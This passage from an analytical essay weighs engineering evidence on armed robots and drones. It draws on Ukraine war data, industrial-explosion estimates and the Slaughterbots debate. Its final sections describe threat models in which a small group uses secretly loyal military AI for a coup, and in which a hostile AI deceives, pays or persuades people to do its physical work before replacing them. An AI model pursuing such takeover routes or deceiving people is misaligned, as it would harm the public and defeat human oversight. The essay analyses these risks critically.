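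In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues proposed reaching full closure, meaning no more imports from Earth, in stages. Lunar factories would first import whole machines, then boxes of electronics, then only chips. Finally, they would make their own chips by building lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Metzger's team thought this could take about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth. They assumed that robots would by then be able to build a lithography machine as easily as people can.

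On Earth, a force would have richer ores and existing factories, and could collect scrap. The few parts it couldn't make itself would also be easy to transport. If chips made up 1% of an 80-kilogram robot, building 10,000 robots a month would take 8 tonnes of chips, which one lorry could carry. A warehouse could hold several years' supply. But an enemy who stopped deliveries before the force had built up that stock could halt production.

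The other missing parts would be harder to store or make. A robot's strong, compact motors usually contain magnets made with neodymium, which makes up only 38 parts per million of the lunar soil in NASA's study, so one kilogram would require processing about 28 tonnes of soil. Ores on Earth are far richer, but separating neodymium from similar elements still takes a large chemical plant. Good bearings need steel balls that are round to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Battery cells need purified chemicals, very even coatings and dry air during assembly. The cells are also heavy. At 8 kilograms per robot, the force would need 80 tonnes a month, and cells slowly lose capacity in storage.

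Nobody has built anything close to NASA's factory. The team proposed starting with a computer and robot arms that could assemble a second set from ready-made modules, but NASA's incoming leadership declined to fund the plan. Other researchers have since built small robots that assemble copies of themselves. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) rates their degree of self-replication as low, because they assemble a few parts that are already complex machines. The first version of RepRap, a 3D printer designed to make its own parts, could print half of its plastic parts but none of its metal or electronics, according to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016).

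### The work people still do

Factories have needed few people for some tasks since at least the 1970s. Freitas and Zachary describe a system at the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand that could make about 500 different metal parts with three operators and a supervisor on each shift. Manual methods would have required about 30 operators for the same output. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 supervisory staff. According to a widely repeated account, one of its factories has made about 50 robots a day since 2001 and can run unattended for up to 30 days. At that rate, seven such factories could make 10,000 robots a month.

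A factory can run for weeks without people, but outside suppliers still provide its materials, electronics and power. Its automation doesn't show that the economy supplying it could also run without people.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the tasks still left to people are too scattered to automate soon. In a conversation published as *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), he cites mining, logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there for the other 1%.

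A long supply chain makes this worse. Suppose a product goes through 200 steps, and each has a 99% chance of running for a week without human help. The chance that all 200 do so is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Stocks of parts between the steps would prevent many stoppages from spreading, but only until the stocks ran out.

Chip factories depend on knowledge as well as labour. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that chip production is so profitable that companies will have good reason to train AI systems on this work. A sufficiently capable system could also read the textbooks and learn by trial and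 error.

Transport and repair add delays. Lee points out that Waymo has working driverless taxis but still needs years to expand, and that Starship's small delivery robots are not everywhere six years after he saw them working well. He doubts that humanoids will replace people in most jobs if an elbow motor wears out after a week. Cotra thinks robots' limited ability to reason and adapt is a bigger obstacle than their bodies.

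Cotra and Lee both try to predict when AI and its machines could maintain themselves and expand if everyone died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical jobs at once, much as language models learned many kinds of writing. Lee's examples are better evidence about how quickly companies have deployed robots so far than about what would happen if AI could do most of the engineering, since none of them involved that help.

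### The industrial explosion

The research organisation Forethought argues that automation could make production grow much faster than it ever has. *The Industrial Explosion*, which it published in 2025, describes three stages. First, AI systems would direct human workers, raising physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, tiny machines would build things from very small components. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses a case for doubling times of a week.

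The argument assumes an AI system that can do human cognitive work, including controlling machines. Today, another factory is of little use without more workers. If factories could make robot workers, the economy could put most of its output into more factories and robots, which would make still more.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the fastest rate at which all American industries could grow together if robots did all the work. He uses official tables showing what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and assumes no new technology beyond the AI itself. He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

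The first doubling would be much slower because the economy has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to make them. Binder expects it to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time for the whole automated economy would be closer to two years than one.

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This works only if those people have the right skills and can get to the mine or chip plant. The argument also doesn't help a force that has to manage without people, since a single task that only humans can do would eventually stop it.

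Binder doesn't think robot hardware will hold back growth. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, and factories could attach tools directly to them instead of giving them hands. This argument works well for new factories but less well for repairing old ones, where the difficulties with hands that Brooks describes would matter more.

Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The robot would have to work around the clock for 1,000 hours, and the example humanoid with a 500-hour MTBF would break down about twice in that time. At 40 hours a week, it would take 25 weeks to pay for itself. Companies would still have a strong reason to buy robots even if the robots were much less reliable than Binder assumes.

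War is a more serious problem for these estimates, because the tables describe a peacetime economy in which suppliers deliver and nobody bombs power stations. They also come from the United States, which imports many of its chips and magnets. A country that had already automated its industry would have an enormous military advantage, and Binder calculates that a two-year lead would mean four times the production. But a growing network of mines, power lines and factories is much easier to find than a hidden store of robots.

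Binder thinks regulation might only delay the expansion, because some country would always want the profits. His estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow is more convincing than any prediction of when one will exist. He accepts that current AI systems are not close to doing everything people do, and his calculation can't be used to predict when they will be.

### Fighting from a stockpile

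A force without an automated economy could still fight for a while using what people had already made. The table shows how long spare robots would keep a force of 10,000 in service if no new ones arrived.

| Spare robots | Time at full strength if robots last 30 days | Time at full strength if robots last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 month | 3 months |
| 30,000 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 120,000 | 1 year | 3 years |

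After the spares ran out, the force would shrink quickly. If losses stayed in proportion to its size, a force of robots that lasted 30 days on average would fall to half strength in 21 days and to a tenth in 69.

Fuel would be no harder to store than the spare robots. If each robot used 5.9 kilowatt-hours a day, as in the example of a soldier's day, generators would burn about 20 tonnes of diesel a day to power all 10,000. Three months' supply would weigh about 1,800 tonnes, while the 30,000 spare robots, at 80 kilograms each, would weigh 2,400 tonnes. The force would also need ammunition and spare parts.

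These estimates assume that machines could unpack, charge, load, repair and command the robots. Today people do nearly all of this, so if they stopped working, most ground robots would be useless within days, no matter how many spares were in storage. With automated depots and reliable autonomy, a stockpile could last for months. After that, the force would need working factories and the industries that supply them.

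The assumption that all human labour would stop is extreme, because a government or a group seizing power could keep some people at work. Cotra asks whether an AI population might need only a thousand people doing unskilled jobs, whom it could direct through earpieces. Lee thinks sustaining a modern industrial society would take tens of millions of people. But a coup or a short war could be over before the stockpile ran out, and in that case the attackers would need only enough people to run the depots.

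## Would a strong robot be more dangerous than a cheap drone?

Anyone stockpiling fighting machines would have to choose between a few strong robots and many cheap drones. Strength adds little to killing when a weapon supplies the force. A robot that could lift a 200-kilogram barbell would shoot no better than one that could barely hold the rifle. One gram of TNT releases about 4,200 joules, enough to lift that barbell just over 2 metres.

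Strength helps indirectly, because a stronger robot can carry more ammunition, armour and batteries, or drag a wounded soldier to safety. But a small vehicle can do these jobs too, so the case for a humanoid depends more on its shape than on its strength.

### Legs, wheels and wings

A humanoid robot is most useful indoors. It can climb a ladder, open a door, squeeze through a tunnel and use equipment made for people, such as a lorry or a fire hose. A small drone can fly through an open window, but a closed door will usually stop it, and thick walls may cut off its radio link.

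| Body | Where it helps | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Stairs, ladders, doors, vehicles and tools made for people | Falls easily; carries little for its price; short running time |
| Four-legged robot | Stairs, rubble, low tunnels | Usually has no hands; carries less than a vehicle |
| Wheels or tracks | Heavy loads, long journeys, waiting in one place | Ladders, most stairs, deep mud |
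| Small flying drone | Crossing walls, rivers and minefields quickly | Closed doors, fog, heavy loads, staying for long |

Armies can also combine simple machines. In July 2026 a Ukrainian brigade used an uncrewed boat to land a ground robot armed with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, according to War on the Rocks' *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). Special forces had raided the same spit in person two years earlier.

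Outdoors, drones are much faster than ground robots. The Droid TW 12.7, the armed robot that covered a crossroads for 45 days, has a top speed of about 6 km/h, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026). It would need more than three hours to cross a 20-kilometre danger zone, while a drone flying at 80 km/h would need 15 minutes. A humanoid running at the winning pace of Beijing's robot half-marathon could cross in 48 minutes, but only on a good road.

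A humanoid could be more dangerous than a drone if its owner wanted to control people rather than kill them. A drone can kill the guard at a door, but it can't search the building, arrest the people inside or check papers at the door. Soldiers and police do this work, and a small group seizing power would need them or a substitute. Nobody has publicly shown a humanoid doing any of it by itself.

### What the same money buys

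Foundation's Phantom costs about $150,000, according to Militarnyi. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives a price of $10,000 to $30,000 for the armed robot at the crossroads. UNN reports that in August 2026 the smallest FPV drones cost 15,000 to 20,000 hryvnia and larger ones cost 30,000 to 60,000. At about 44 hryvnia to the dollar, that is roughly $340 to $450 and $680 to $1,360. A year earlier, Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* gave a typical price of about $400.

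The $150,000 price of one Phantom would buy 5 to 15 armed ground robots or roughly 110 to 440 small attack drones. Ukrainian operators estimated that only 10 to 15% of missions by cheap FPV drones succeed. Even at that rate, spending the same amount on $1,000 drones would result in 15 to 22 successful attacks.

The Phantom costs far more per kilogram of load than a Termit cargo robot, even though carrying supplies might seem a fairer test for a reusable machine. Defence Blog puts the Termit's average price at about $12,000, or $48 per kilogram if it carries 250 kilograms. The Phantom MK-1, which carries 20 kilograms, costs $7,500 per kilogram. If the newer MK2 cost the same as the MK-1 and carried the 90 kilograms its maker claims, the figure would still be about $1,700.

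Humanoids could become much cheaper. Unitree launched the child-sized G1 at about $16,000 in 2024, although it can lift only a few kilograms. But purchase prices leave out crews and repairs, and repairs cost more when robots don't share parts. Ukraine has about 550 models of ground robot from 270 manufacturers, and a Ukrainian officer quoted by BGR complained that they have different motors, bolts and power connectors.

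### What stops ground robots

Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones hit 4,073 Russian ground robots between 1 January and 23 November 2026. The monthly total fell from 460 in January to 215 in March, then rose to a peak of 511 in August, Fraza reports. Units film each hit, and Brave1 checks the footage.

The ministry counts robots that its drones "destroyed or disabled". Russian crews may have repaired some of the disabled ones, and Ukrainian drones may have hit them again. Robots lost to mines, artillery or breakdowns don't appear in the total.

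The 4,073 hits can't be turned into a loss rate without knowing the size of the Russian fleet. That many hits would be ruinous for a force that had 5,000 robots over the year, but tolerable for one that had 40,000. Dividing the hits by the roughly 171,000 robot missions Ukraine reported between January and October would also be wrong, because Ukrainian robots carried out those missions. That count also leaves out failed missions, including many in which a robot was lost.

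Russia makes similar claims on a smaller scale. Sputnik's *Russia Wipes Out Ukrainian Supply Robots Amid Tightening Encirclement of Enemy* (2026), a Russian state media report, cites a commander who claimed that at least 10 Ukrainian robots were destroyed in the Kharkiv region in a week. In Soha's *Lính Nga nói rõ điểm yếu của robot mặt đất Ukraine*, a Russian drone commander called Lis says the robots are slow and can't dodge, so a single drone is often enough to destroy one.

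One hit doesn't always stop a robot, though. In March 2026 a Ukrainian robot called Bizon travelled about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost its radio link, but the soldier survived. The mission took 12 hours, an average of about 2 km/h. But War on the Rocks reports that Ukraine often loses ground robots to drones, mines, gunfire, lost connections and difficult terrain.

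Jamming can leave a robot standing still in the open. In late 2020 the American research organisation RAND ran a war game in which 11 remotely controlled ground robots supported American tanks and infantry vehicles against Russian forces. The operators struggled to keep their links to the robots, which kept stopping and starting and were easy to shoot as a result, according to Kurir's *RUSI PRVI PUT KORISTILI ROBOTE U NAPADU NA UKRAJINCE*. In early 2024 Russia sent at least two tracked robots with grenade launchers towards a Ukrainian brigade near Bakhmut. Small drones apparently destroyed them, but nobody has established whether jamming had stopped the robots first.

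However, Kirichenko (2026) argues in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones and harder to spot than lorries. He may well be right about supply runs, where a robot can wait for its link to return, but an assault robot that stops in front of an enemy position has much less time to wait.

Legs would let a robot cross some ditches and rubble that stop wheeled vehicles, but they wouldn't protect it from mines, and a humanoid is heavy enough to set off many of the mines meant for people. The enemy can also capture any robot that gets stuck. Militarnyi warns that a captured humanoid could give away sensitive data, which is less of a problem for a drone that blows itself up.

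A stronger robot could carry thicker armour, but probably not enough to protect it from drones, since even tanks are vulnerable and a robot the size of a person could carry far less armour than they do. The "kill zone" near the front now reaches 20 kilometres, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks for assaults because cheap drones find and hit them, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

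### What drones do to soldiers

Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, claims to have killed 7,354 Russian soldiers and wounded 12,671 in November 2026. UA.News' *New Record* (2026) reports that this total of 20,025 was 29% of the 68,104 Russian casualties Ukraine claimed for the month. The branch had claimed 13,468 casualties in September and 16,796 in October. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, linked November's rise to more Russian infantry assaults. Soldiers are easier to hit when they leave their trenches, though better drones may also have contributed.

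Other Ukrainian units have drones too. Ukraine attributed 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties it claimed in September, or about 71%, to drones of all kinds. No independent body has confirmed these figures. The figure for Russian robot losses also comes from Ukraine, and the same Delta system records both. Units submit videos and earn credit for confirmed hits, so they have a reason to claim as many as the checkers will accept.

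The Unmanned Systems Forces flew more than 100,000 sorties in the first half of November and claimed 10,053 casualties, according to UNN's *An impressive figure* (2026). That is about ten sorties per casualty. If each sortie used up a $1,000 drone, each casualty would have cost about $10,000 in drones. To match that, a $150,000 humanoid would have to kill or wound 15 soldiers before being lost. This comparison is very rough, since many sorties are reconnaissance flights from which the drone returns, some drones cost far more than $1,000, and the casualty claims may be too high.

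Ground robots do much less of the fighting than drones. Combat accounts for 2% of their tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, according to War on the Rocks. If that share held across the whole army, its robots would have carried out about 630 combat missions in October.

This doesn't prove that the ground robot is a bad weapon, because commanders mostly use it to keep drivers off dangerous roads. They have also had far more drones to attack with. Russian ground robots are rare targets for the same reason. *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units logged 200,218 drone hits of all kinds in June, only 370 of them on ground robots.

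### The Slaughterbots dispute

Two experts disagreed about whether small autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction. In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with tiny explosive charges. The victims include politicians and student activists.

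Russell feared cheap weapons that a few people could launch in huge numbers, and he wanted to draw attention away from the robots seen in films. He told Crowder (2017) that a senior Pentagon official had assured him autonomous weapons wouldn't take over the world like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, but he wasn't worried about that. He later told Breaking Defense (*Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, 2019) that even swarms of robot tanks didn't worry him much, because each tank would cost around $9 million and there were far cheaper ways to kill a city's inhabitants.

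In December, Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film science fiction in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Russell and his colleagues Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces much of their reply.

Russell and Scharre largely agreed about the technology. Russell thought a wartime crash programme could produce such weapons in less than two years, partly because a drone that worked only half the time would be good enough. Scharre accepted that the technology existed, according to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). Evidence from the war supports them both. Drones can now steer themselves to a marked target and sometimes choose one, although they are bigger than the ones in the film and generally look for vehicles rather than faces.

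Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce small drones as weapons of mass destruction. But Russell's group expected an arms race to make them smaller and more numerous, and probably cheaper than an AK-47. A Lawfare article from the same period also estimated that they would be easy to mass-produce.

The war has strongly supported the prediction about production. The cheapest FPV drones now cost about as much as a rifle. Ukraine ordered drones worth 333.6 billion hryvnia (about $7.6 billion) in the first half of 2026, and FPV drones made up the largest share, according to *Defence Ministry contracts over UAH 333 billion worth of drones* (2026). UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) reports that by the autumn, Ukraine's orders for FPV drones were 54% above the total for 2025.

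But Scharre's doubt was about what governments would build them for, and Ukraine buys its drones to fight an invading army. Russell's group warned that armies could easily turn such weapons on civilians. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators deliberately attacked civilians in the Kherson region. The operators chose victims one at a time, so the attacks support the warning about civilians but not the idea of a weapon that kills thousands at once.

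Scharre argued that people could shoot down, jam or trap small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell's group doubted that anyone would soon find a cheap way to defend a wide area. They pointed to the Blitz, when British defences were still no more than 1.5% effective after 40,000 bomber sorties.

Each side has been partly right. Jamming brings down many drones, and Ukraine hangs nets over its roads, much as Scharre suggested. Russia and Ukraine responded to jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Ukraine alone received 374,000 of these in 2025, according to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones* (2026). Defences make each attack less likely to succeed, but they haven't made the roads near the front safe.

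Shooting drones down is affordable only when the target is expensive. UNN reports that a Ukrainian interceptor with a starting price of $1,000 can destroy a Russian Shahed drone worth $40,000 to $70,000. But the interceptor would cost more than twice as much as the smallest FPV drones. Its range is only 23 kilometres, which supports Russell's objection that a defender would need interceptors almost everywhere.

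Scharre thought that governments could keep military-grade weapons away from **terrorists**, and that terrorists couldn't organise a large coordinated attack anyway. Russell's group replied that autonomy would remove the need for an organisation, and that the armed group ISIS had enough money to buy millions of such weapons if they reached the black market. A war between two states can't settle this disagreement. No armed group is publicly known to have launched thousands of autonomous drones, but the war has made the necessary parts and skills much more common.

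Russell's case depends most on the argument about scale. He told Crowder that human pilots would be enough for a few dozen drones but not for tens of thousands. Ukraine has since shown that a state can use people on that scale. Its drone branch flew 100,000 sorties in two weeks, even though each strike usually needs a small crew. Russell's point remains strong for a small group, which couldn't recruit and train thousands of pilots, so autonomy would matter far more to it than to Ukraine's army.

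They also disagreed about whether a ban would help. Scharre argued that it couldn't stop terrorists from making crude weapons out of hobby drones. Russell agreed that people would still make small numbers, but thought a treaty could keep large quantities off the market, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons. States have not agreed on a ban, so this is untested. Ukraine's experience gives some support to Russell's distinction between small and large quantities. When the price of optical fibre rose sharply in 2026, the government had to change its contracts to keep drones arriving, but the increase would have had little effect on a group that wanted only a dozen.

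## How are claims about killer robots tested against engineering evidence?

Predictions about killer robots often include a date but no explanation of what has to work by then. Engineers can check these predictions by calculating what is physically possible, rating how mature the technology is, projecting a trend forward, or looking at how similar forecasts turned out.

### Physical upper bounds

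A physical upper bound is the best performance that the laws of nature allow for a given set of parts. A claim that exceeds the bound is false for any machine made of those parts, so engineers can reject it without building a prototype. The example robot's three-day walk fails this test with ordinary lithium-ion cells, because a cell would run out after 40 hours even if it carried only its own weight.

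Analysts can also estimate the limits of harm. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Anyone who claims such a disease would cause extinction therefore has to explain what would happen to the survivors.

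A calculated limit can be wrong if it rests on wrong assumptions about the parts. In 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that as a flying machine gets bigger, its weight grows faster than its wing area. He concluded that carrying even one person would take some new metal or new force. Two years later the Wright brothers flew with wood, cloth and a light petrol engine. Newcomb's scaling rule was correct, but he had underestimated what engineers could do with existing materials. The 40-hour limit also depends on an assumption, about the robot's power source, and no longer applies if the robot carries diesel.

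Passing the test also gives no idea of when anyone will build the machine.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA devised technology readiness levels in the 1970s to judge whether a technology was ready for a spacecraft. At level 4 the parts work together in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use. The table gives rough ratings for some of the abilities a robot force might need. Another engineer could reasonably rate most of them one level higher or lower.

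| Ability | Rough level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies under remote control | 9 | Routine use in Ukraine |
| Steering a drone onto a target that a pilot has marked | 9 | Routine use in Ukraine |
| A humanoid changing its own battery | 6 to 7 | Company demonstrations with a fixed rack |
| Small robots replacing each other's modules | 4 | Laboratory experiments |
| A humanoid clearing a defended building by itself | 2 to 3 | Modelling, and demonstrations of separate skills |
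| Factories and mines that make everything they need without people | 2 | Designs on paper |

A machine is no more ready than its least ready essential part, so these ratings put the film robot at level 2 or 3. But a machine made entirely of level 9 parts can still be at a low level. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists integrating the components within a robot's body among the main engineering challenges, and ratings of separate parts don't measure that integration. The scale also doesn't measure cost or show how long the next level will take.

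A project can pass a maturity test and still have problems in development. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106–398*, which contains the defence act for fiscal 2001, barred the Joint Strike Fighter from entering full development until the defence secretary had certified that its key technologies were mature enough. It also required the version that lands vertically to have flown for at least 20 hours. The aircraft, now called the F-35, entered development in 2001, then ran years late and far over budget.

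### Extrapolated trends

An analyst can project a trend only if somebody has measured it. Public data cover robot sprint times, humanoid shipments and Ukrainian supply missions, but not humanoid reliability, which matters more to self-maintenance.

Suppose a humanoid robot today has a mean time between failures of 250 hours. To have a good chance of running for a month without a failure, it would need about 6,800 hours, which is nearly five doublings. That would take just under five years if reliability doubled every year, or about 24 years if it doubled every five. Nobody has published the data needed to choose between these rates.

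A measured trend can also stop abruptly. The winning robot's time over 100 metres fell by 60% in one year, and two more falls of that size would bring it to 1.4 seconds in 2028. To run that time from a standing start, the robot would have to accelerate at about ten times the force of gravity, and on an ordinary track its feet would slip at a small fraction of that acceleration. This physical limit rules out that extrapolation, but it can't be used to predict when the improvement will slow down.

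### How earlier forecasts turned out

In Section 220 of the defence act that set conditions for the fighter, the U.S. Congress also set a goal that a third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, and a third of deep-strike aircraft by 2010. It reserved $100 million for research towards these goals.

Vehicles driven remotely by a person would have counted toward the ground target, which called for "remotely controlled technology". The target also covered only vehicles bought through the Future Combat System, a planned family of crewed and uncrewed army vehicles. Later accounts have made it sound broader. For example, FedScoop, a news site about government technology, describes it as 30% of all Army vehicles.

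The Army missed the target. Its acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. The Pentagon had already cancelled the Future Combat System in 2009, so the planned fleet, which was supposed to be one-third unmanned, never existed.

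The programme's main ground robot was the MULE, a six-wheeled vehicle of about 2.5 tonnes. In 2002 engineers working on an early prototype expected an armed version to be ready for the field by 2008. The Army cancelled the transport and mine-clearing versions in December 2009 and the armed version in July 2011. The project never reached the field, even though it didn't need to solve autonomous targeting, since soldiers would have fired the armed version's weapons remotely. But a cancellation is weak evidence about what engineers can build, because armies also drop projects when money runs short or priorities change.

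Russia tested the Uran-9, a tracked robot with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles, in the war in Syria. In 2018 a Russian defence ministry research institute reported that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among buildings, they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, although the maker advertises at least 3 kilometres. An industry source said it had performed well. Russia formally accepted the robot into service in January 2019 despite the reported failures, so official acceptance isn't good evidence that a weapon works.

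In 2020 the U.S. Army's chief of staff told senators that the service was "aggressively pursuing" unmanned ground vehicles. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned FedScoop that such vehicles face problems in cities that their training didn't cover. An officer who led the Army's work on automated systems agreed that this challenge was "not solved".

Other forecasts have greatly underestimated the speed of progress. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. It took 19 years. In a 2004 book the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that anyone could write rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. By 2010 Google's experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people aboard to take over if necessary.

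Some optimistic forecasts about driverless cars have also failed. In 2016 Ford promised to have them in commercial service in large numbers by 2021, but it missed that date and closed its self-driving venture the following year. Ford had misjudged when the cars would be in wide use, whereas the sceptics had been wrong about a first demonstration. Many disputes about robots could similarly involve one side predicting a demonstration and the other a force deployed in the field.

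Ground robots in Ukraine eventually did something like what Congress had wanted for the US military, but a decade late. They are mostly small, cheap cargo carriers, unlike the MULE or the Uran-9. Those two failures were a poor guide to the future of military ground robots, because they involved large, expensive vehicles and the war created an urgent need for simpler ones.

The main weakness of this method is that its results depend on which past cases are chosen for comparison. Army robot programmes suggest long delays, while board games suggest that machines arrive early. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, had the same difficulty estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. He found dozens or hundreds of groups of past events that could serve as comparisons, so he had to summarise the results as ranges and weighted averages.

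### Multiplying the requirements

The film robot has to meet all five requirements (strength, a day's energy, self-maintenance, choosing targets and supply), so the chance of success is lower than for any one of them. If each has an 80% chance of being met by some date and they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The complete machine can be unlikely even if each requirement will probably be met. If five independent requirements each have a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is 59%. At 50% each, it is 3%.

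The weak point is the assumption of independence. A much better AI system might help design motors, control hands and recognise targets, so success at one requirement would make the others more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a system appears. If it does, each requirement has a 98% chance, and if it doesn't, each has 62%. The average for each requirement is still 80%, but the chance of meeting all five is now:

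0.5 × 0.98⁵ + 0.5 × 0.62⁵ ≈ 0.50

Meeting one requirement can also make others harder to meet. In a single robot, for example, weight used for strong joints leaves less for batteries and spare parts. The chance of meeting all the requirements could then be below 33%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, calls a related mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". People divide an event into many stages, give each a modest probability, and forget to ask how likely each stage is once the earlier ones have succeeded. In one of his examples, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2015 by imagining six hurdles and giving him about a 50% chance of clearing each. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of clearing the sixth should be higher than 50%.

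There may also be several ways to cause the same harm. If three independent routes each had a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Real routes usually share some requirements, such as reliable autonomy, so the true figure would be lower. Multiplying the probabilities of each step is therefore most useful for a claim about one particular route in which every step is necessary.

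### Four threat models

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, how, and under what conditions. The table shows which of the five requirements apply to each of four common threat models. The last model has two rows because an AI's needs would change if it outlived the people who maintain its machines.

| Threat model | Superhuman strength | A day's energy on board | Self-maintenance | Choosing targets alone | Supply without people |
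|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone self-sufficient killer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to outlast its stores |
| A state's robot force | No | Useful | No | Useful when jamming cuts the link | No |
| A small group seizing power | No | Useful | A few technicians could do it | Mostly yes | No, if the stockpile lasts |
| A hostile AI, while people still run the economy | No | No | No | Depends on the attack | No |
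| A hostile AI, once people are gone | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

#### A lone self-sufficient killer

The need to meet several requirements at once counts most heavily against this machine, because it must meet four in one body. It could recharge from household sockets but would then depend on a power grid that people run. It is also the least ready of the four machines by the ratings above. Even if someone built it, it would be a single machine that an ordinary anti-tank weapon could destroy.

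#### A state's robot force

None of the five requirements is essential, because a government can have its factories build the robots, its mechanics repair them and its soldiers steer them. Ukraine already has a force like this, which mainly carries supplies but includes a few armed robots. It is unclear how much of the human work software will take over.

Such a force could use robots other than humanoids. According to The Indian Express, Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that for simpler scouting and supply missions, robots on four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper than humanoids and easier to use in large numbers.

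#### A small group seizing power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. A head of state might openly give robots orders that soldiers would refuse. A developer of military AI might secretly make it loyal to himself. A few people might get sole access to an AI far better than anyone else's at planning and hacking.

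According to the paper, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so the robots wouldn't have to defeat a whole army. They also wouldn't have to last long. The example humanoid would probably break down within a month, which rules it out as a lone killer, but it has an 87% chance of running for three days, which could be reliable enough for a coup.

Autonomy matters much more here because a small group couldn't recruit an operator for every robot. The Chinese military has also shown some interest in robots that could control people rather than kill them. In June 2025, China's National University of Defense Technology announced a competition that envisioned robots checking identities, conducting discipline inspections and patrolling military bases, according to The Indian Express. The competition was meant to develop these skills, so it doesn't show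 that robots already have them.

Engineering evidence can help estimate how many robots and technicians a coup would take, but it can't establish whether other units would stay out or whether someone could hide a loyalty in the software. Either could decide the outcome.

#### A hostile AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI much more capable than people would not need a robot army at first. It could get money over the internet and get people to do physical work for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. It would need machines only later, to replace those people. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the weakness of today's humanoid robots would not protect people against the early stages of a takeover.

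Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which route the AI would take. They compare it to a strong chess program, which will predictably beat an amateur even though its moves are hard to predict. This makes their argument hard to test with engineering evidence, because ruling out one route leaves all the others. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on how capable the AI is and whether people would notice and stop it, neither of which can be tested with evidence about motors and batteries.

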